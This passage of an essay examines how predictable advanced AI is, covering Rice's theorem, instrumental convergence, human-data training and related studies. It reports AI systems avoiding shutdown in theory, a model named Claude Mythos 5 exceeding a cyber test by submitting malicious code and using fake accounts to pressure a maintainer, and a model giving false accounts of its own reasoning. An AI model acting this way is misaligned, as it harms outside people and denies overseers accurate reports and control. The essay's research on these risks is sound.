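### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no method can determine for every program whether it has a particular kind of behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

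Suppose a bank wants a checker that can read any program and determine whether it will ever send money abroad. Someone could take any program P, block it from sending money, and write a new program that runs P and then sends one pound abroad. The new program sends money if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the checker is impossible.

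The theorem allows for a checker that gives correct answers about many programs and "don't know" about the rest. It also allows proofs about particular programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gives the example of a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can verify completely from its source code. The bank can choose to accept only programs that come with a proof.

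Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run for ever. A language model that can read and write only a limited amount of text always stops, so one could in principle check its behaviour by trying every possible input. This is impractical, because with 100,000 different tokens there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. But a proof can sometimes cover cases too numerous to test. For example, it is easy to prove that the square of every even number is divisible by 4 without checking each number. Rice's theorem does not rule out similar proofs about such a language model, but nobody yet understands large networks well enough to produce them.

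The theorem has no special connection with intelligence either. It applies to collections of programs that include very stupid ones, and it would apply to a program that emulated a brain. It therefore gives no reason to think that an engineered mind is less predictable than an emulated one.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

The main reply to Vinge is that people can often predict where a process will end without predicting its steps. Suppose a club player with a rating of 1,800 plays an engine rated 3,600. The standard rating formula gives the player an expected score of

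1 / (1 + 10^((3600 − 1800)/400)) ≈ 0.00003

or about one point in 30,000 games. The formula is unreliable for such a large gap, but nobody would bet on the player. If the player has an even chance of guessing each of the engine's next 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a trillion. The player can be nearly certain of the result and almost as certain of being wrong about how the game will go.

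*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess opponent to explain how a player can be unable to predict Deep Blue's moves and still expect to lose to it. Before each move, the player writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's forecast for the next move is the same against either machine, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the machine has probably found something the player missed, and the player should become more confident of losing.

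In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. To predict the arrival, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. The same reasoning works for a machine only if people know its aim and have good reason to think it capable enough in that setting.

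It also predicts only the part of the result that the machine is aiming at. A club player knows that the engine will win, but not on which square the game will end or which pieces will be left. Those details don't matter in chess, but elsewhere people care about many things they never thought to specify. The passenger also expects the friend not to drive across a playground to save time, because the friend has a decent person's ordinary concerns as well as the aim of reaching the airport. Yampolskiy points out that most of the countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world are undesirable. Someone who knows only that a machine will meet its target can't rule out the undesirable ways.

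Prediction is also difficult because people react to the system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that nobody can observe in advance what happens when a very capable system operates on a large scale among people and machines that know about it, because no such situation has existed before. Those people and machines may also change their behaviour once they expect the system to predict it. If a trading program can tell which shares a pension fund will buy next month, the fund has a reason to buy different ones. A chess engine, by contrast, faces one opponent under fixed rules.

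Physics makes some outcomes easier to rule out. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict about systems such as the weather, though their statistics may remain predictable. People can therefore be confident that a machine's plan would fail if it depended on forecasting the weather on a particular afternoon ten years ahead. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. These limits are firm but leave a huge range of possible outcomes.

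### Resources and survival

People who don't know a machine's aims might still predict what it would need to achieve them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any efficient system with a goal would have four subgoals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists these as becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. Nobody would have to program them in. A machine trying to cure malaria and one trying to calculate digits of pi could both do more with more computers, and both would stop making progress if someone switched them off.

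Bostrom called his version of this argument the instrumental convergence thesis. He thought this way of predicting would work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what is useful to them. It would also apply to agents with apparently modest aims. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep recounting them, if the extra checks had no downside for it.

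He added several qualifications. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. An agent might change its goals so that others can trust its promises. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence. Acquiring resources isn't worthwhile if the effort outweighs the benefit.

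A simple calculation shows both the appeal of the thesis and a weakness. Suppose a machine can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If an observer knows nothing about its aims and treats each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 75% chance that it prefers to stay on. If staying on offered 1,000 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99.9%. But these figures depend on how the observer counts outcomes. If being switched off on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday counts as three different outcomes, the 75% falls to 50% for the same machine.

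The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has made this kind of criticism. A claim about "most" aims requires a probability distribution over aims, and whoever makes the claim has to specify and justify one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he found that even randomly chosen aims would make an agent somewhat more likely to keep its options open and to preserve its aims. He found no such tendency towards most of the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Developers also don't choose aims at random when they train a machine. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, they are trying to produce one of the aims that would make it an exception to such a claim.

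*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving a machine's incentive directly from assumptions about what it needs to keep working, without any distribution over goals. The paper concedes to Gallow that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size doesn't amount to a prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a 90% chance of achieving its aim if it stays on and a 60% chance if its operators switch it off, because another system might finish the job. If it resists and fails, the operators will switch it off and cancel the project, and the chance will drop to 20%. Resisting is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 57% of the time. The machine has a reason to stay on in every case, but whether it resists depends on its chance of success, and so on how closely people are watching.

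*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews the leading defences of the thesis and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence by seeking power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more modestly that if agents with most possible goals would tend to pursue something, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before release that their own agent won't. That is a sound reason to test for attempts to gain resources or avoid shutdown, as researchers now do with real models, but it provides no estimate of how often the tests will find such attempts.

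### Which predictions fail

The arguments bear differently on a machine's capability, workings, aims, actions and results.

| Argument | What it makes hard to predict | What it leaves open to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A score doesn't fix a mechanism | Workings, and actions in unfamiliar settings | Capability on tasks like those tested |
| Possible minds vary widely, and ability doesn't fix aims | Aims, for someone who knows only that the machine is capable | Aims, as far as people understand what training produces |
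| Nobody has examples above the human level | Capability and results, where people can't check the work | Capability and results, where checking is easy |
| Foreseeing every move takes equal intelligence | Exact actions, especially the most skilful ones | Common actions, and results the machine is known to aim at |
| Rice's theorem | No particular machine's behaviour | Anything that someone can prove about that machine |

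Only the first two arguments give a reason to expect an engineered mind to be less predictable than a copied one of equal ability. Faithfully copying a brain determines much of how the resulting mind works and what it aims for, but requiring a machine to outperform people determines neither. Uncertainty about aims has the widest effects, because the main reply to Vinge works only when people know what the machine is trying to achieve. They could then foresee much of the result even if every move surprised them. If they did not know its aim, they could use instrumental convergence to predict some of what the machine might need, but very little of what it would do with it.

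## The view that training on human data makes it predictable

Every leading language model is first trained to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. Some researchers therefore expect these models to share many human concepts and values, which would let people predict them partly as they predict one another. By contrast, a machine built only to outperform people could work in almost any way and have almost any goal.

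Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that models inherit an approximation of human values from their training text. The values in so many people's writing mostly average out to something ordinary, and he thinks developers can adjust the result to be "honest and helpful and harmless". A system that learned only from its own experience would lack this starting point. In OpenAI's early days, researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

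A model that had read about races would know that racers aim to finish. It might still drive in circles, because it could know what people value without valuing it too. There is much better evidence that models share human concepts than that they reliably act on human values.

### A model trained on people's choices

One way to measure a model's human likeness is by how well it predicts what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices in these experiments. In one common kind of experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees after each choice how much it paid. The training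 took about five days on a single chip.

The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average error on their choices, measured as −log *p*, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. The typical probability given to the choice a person made was therefore 64% for Centaur, 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur also predicted people well when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third slot machine, or moved to logic problems, which they had left out of the training.

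Llama's own score is the best evidence here that training on human text makes a model humanlike. Nobody had trained Llama to predict experimental choices, yet it did almost as well as models built to do so. It had some help, because it saw each participant's earlier choices, and even a program that assumed people repeat themselves would often beat chance.

Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order and still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that it relied on superficial patterns in the choices, although it did best with the true instructions. But not following the order was arguably sensible, since the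 record given to the model showed that participants did not always press J.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports a more telling test on smaller models trained on the same data. The test kept the form of each record but hid what the participants had seen and what their choices had earned. The models lost 75.7% of their gains from training and did worse than chance, so they had been using the content of the tasks.

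Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur struggled to reproduce characteristic human patterns when it had to play through the tasks itself, although Binz's team had found its play similar to people's in three experiments. In a card-sorting test outside its training, it kept applying old rules substantially more than people do. Science (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. A copied brain would forget a long list of digits because its memory is limited, but Centaur has no such limit, so it can learn to imitate forgetting only from records of people who forgot.

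An AI trained on human data is therefore least certain to resemble people in situations where nobody has recorded their behavior. The average errors of Oh and Gobet's eight main models differed by only 0.028 on experiments like those in their training, but by 0.244 on 18 new ones. On the new experiments, only three of all 14 trained models beat the best model without such training.

### Concepts that different networks share

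Networks might also end up with recognisable concepts because they all model the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it, for example, are different kinds of data about the same scene.

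Researchers often test the hypothesis by comparing which items two networks represent as similar. They might run 1,024 pictures through a vision network and the pictures' captions through a language model. For each picture, they find its ten nearest neighbours, the pictures that the vision network represents most similarly. They then find the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model and count how many match. Two unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. That is far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

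Balestriero and LeCun also proved that convergence must happen under certain conditions. Their proof covers a form of JEPA, LeCun's design for predicting representations, which learns from pairs of inputs that should have similar representations. Suppose one network learns from pairs of photographs and another from pairs of captions, and each pair shows or describes the same scene. If *F* is the photograph network and *G* the caption network, then for every scene *z*

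F(photograph of z) = Q · G(caption of z)

where *Q* is one rotation that works for all scenes. Rotating a map does not change the distances between towns, so the two networks agree about how similar any two scenes are. The proof assumes that the pairs in both kinds of data relate the same scenes, that every caption fully identifies its scene, and that training finds the best possible solution. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows.

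Balestriero and LeCun treat next-token prediction as a JEPA with poor pairs, because it matches the beginning of a document with its continuation. The two parts share a style as well as a subject, so the network uses some of its capacity on style, which has no counterpart in a photograph. A text JEPA with better pairs and only 109 million parameters reached 18.4% agreement. On the same collection of text, next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many training samples as a JEPA with better pairs to reach the same agreement.

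This result only partly supports the claim that human data makes a machine predictable. If networks share concepts because they describe the same world, a machine that learned from cameras, without any human writing, could also have recognisable concepts. Text prediction, the method that imitates people most directly, is a slow way to learn these concepts. We also cannot infer aims from agreement about which scenes are similar, since a lifeguard and a thief could have the same concept of a crowded beach.

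Researchers still disagree about how much networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues suspect some of the apparent agreement is chance correlation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks agree much more on the relations between items than on exact distances.

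### Unfamiliar methods

A machine can share people's concepts and still use them in unfamiliar ways. In 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the computations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its computations estimated the rough size of the answer, while others found the last digit using what the researchers compared to a lookup table, in which a 6 and a 9 lead to a 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which it had not done.

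The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition by being trained to predict the correct digits. People also misdescribe their own thinking, so the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method does not prove that it is unlike us. But the mismatch matters for predicting the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry will get 85. A model with a slightly wrong estimate might get 85 or 105, and could make the same kind of error on 32 + 51, where there is nothing to carry.

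The model's explanations are sometimes right. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it performing the steps it described. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. A reader could not have told from the wording which explanation was accurate.

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), searched its network for concepts that human games did not seem to contain. They kept the concepts they could teach to another version of the network using examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried some new positions. All four improved, though they did not find every move.

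So people can learn at least some concepts from a machine that never imitated them. How many is unclear, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that were hardest to teach. Chess also gave the grandmasters an unusual advantage, since they already knew the rules and exactly what AlphaZero was trained to achieve.

### A little training with broad effects

Further training can change inherited values in ways that developers don't expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and no warning. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original model gave no malicious answers. These answers disappeared when the team changed the training requests so that the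 user asked for insecure code for a security class.

Training on human data may explain why the requests mattered. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, whereas a teacher who writes the same code for a class is not. The model may have learned from human writing what kind of person would give such answers, and taken on that character.

If this explanation is right, the model's conduct makes sense in human terms, but only in hindsight. A developer who expected training on code to affect only the model's code would have been badly wrong. The model learned cruel characters from the same text that gave it ordinary values, and a few thousand examples were enough to make it act like one of those characters.

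### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Good values make a system predictable only if it acts on them consistently. Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is 100 milligrams. One model always recommends 110, while another recommends 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, which divides into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The first model's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance. A pharmacist who tests the first model can subtract 10 from every later answer. Testing the second shows how often it errs in each direction, but not which way it will err next.

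Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to study several models from 2025 on tasks that included science exams and repairs to real software. They generally sampled at least 30 answers to each question. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of their error. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so the team also compared different answers to the same question. The answers with longer reasoning were again more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

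In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The inconsistent share of those errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. This share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic, because it also depends on how much the model's consistent errors shrink. For example, if a larger model reduces squared bias from 60 to 10 and variance, which measures inconsistency, from 40 to 20, the inconsistent share of its error rises from 40% to 67%.

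Averaging several answers reduces this kind of error. The average of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance of one answer, and the same bias. But an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email usually can't correct the error this way.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear right answers, where they think training rewarded roughly the right thing. When developers reward the wrong thing, errors can be consistent, as with the boats that circled for points, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could come to dominate as models improve.

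### What a model says and what it does

People often predict what others will do by asking them. An employer who wants to know whether an accountant would falsify a record can start by asking the accountant. A security incident in July 2026 showed that a language model's answer to such a question can be a very poor guide to what it will do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately switched on internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project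 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the team found similar results in other companies' models.

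Mythos 5 evidently had the human concept of harm, because it could apply the concept when asked, but this did not determine what it did while pursuing a goal. People also make excuses for conduct they would condemn if asked, and human writing contains plenty of examples, so the model may have learned the behaviour from that writing. Even so, someone who had asked the model beforehand and relied on its answer would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

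The task called for hacking and the safeguards were off, so the investigation was not a fair sample of everyday use. But it still shows that testing a model's moral judgement isn't enough for a developer to establish how the model will act. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning includes the possibility that it is in a simulation.

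### Whether the likeness fades

Models learn to imitate humans mostly in pretraining, but the later stages of training now use as much computation or more. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with versions of the same models that had gone through later training. They used Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The later versions were almost always worse at predicting people, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

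The loss also grew with each generation of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, and the pretrained models became more like people over the same period. Still, a growing loss is what one would expect if training for performance gradually replaced human habits.

The study also found that details such as a participant's age, nationality and education barely changed how well the models predicted that participant's choices. Unlike a copied brain, the models resemble people in general and are not much help in predicting a particular person's choices.

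Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can move a model from what it learned from human data. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), one side holds that reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning already present after pretraining. The other side has evidence that, with enough training, models find strategies the pretrained version lacked.

Even if the first side is right, the model could end up behaving very differently. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. The ideal result of such training gives each answer *y* a probability

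p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model would give a certain answer once in a million attempts. If that answer earns 14β more reward than any of the others, which all earn the same, training multiplies its odds by about 1.2 million and its probability rises to 55%. The training has added nothing that was not already possible, but it has turned something almost no person would write into the model's usual answer.

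A model above human level also has less to imitate. It can learn from people how to prove theorems, but nobody has written examples of proofs that are beyond people. The Unique Games proof that Moshkovitz could hardly read is consistent with this. But on experiments that were new to it, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, which suggests that developers could restore some likeness to people by training for it.

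### How to measure the change

When a model's answers in psychology experiments become less like people's, the model does not necessarily become harder to predict. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A model that always says 5 cents is less like people than one that often says 10, but easier to predict. Binz's team found the greatest loss of likeness in reasoning and in experiments on language, and some of the loss in reasoning may not make models harder to predict.

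Better evidence would come from choices without a right answer, such as how much of $10 to share with a stranger or whether to report a friend's mistake. A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during reinforcement learning and give each the same new situations. A panel of people would forecast what each copy and a group of human participants would do. If the forecasts got steadily worse for later copies but stayed equally accurate for the participants, the model would be losing the kind of human likeness that helps people predict it. The situations would have to include long tasks with tools, because the incident with Mythos 5 arose during a task and not in answer to a question.

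The developer could also ask each copy what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation. If an early copy says it would stop at a forbidden step in 95 cases out of 100 and stops in 90, its answers predict its behavior fairly well. If a later copy gives the same answers but stops in only 60, its behavior has moved away from the human values it still states.

To study abilities beyond the human level, researchers could repeat Schut's experiment without first discarding the concepts that are hard to teach. They would draw a random sample of concepts from each new version of a system and record the share that experts can learn well enough to predict the system's choices in new cases. A falling share would show that the system was moving beyond what people can follow, even if its scores and explanations looked the same.
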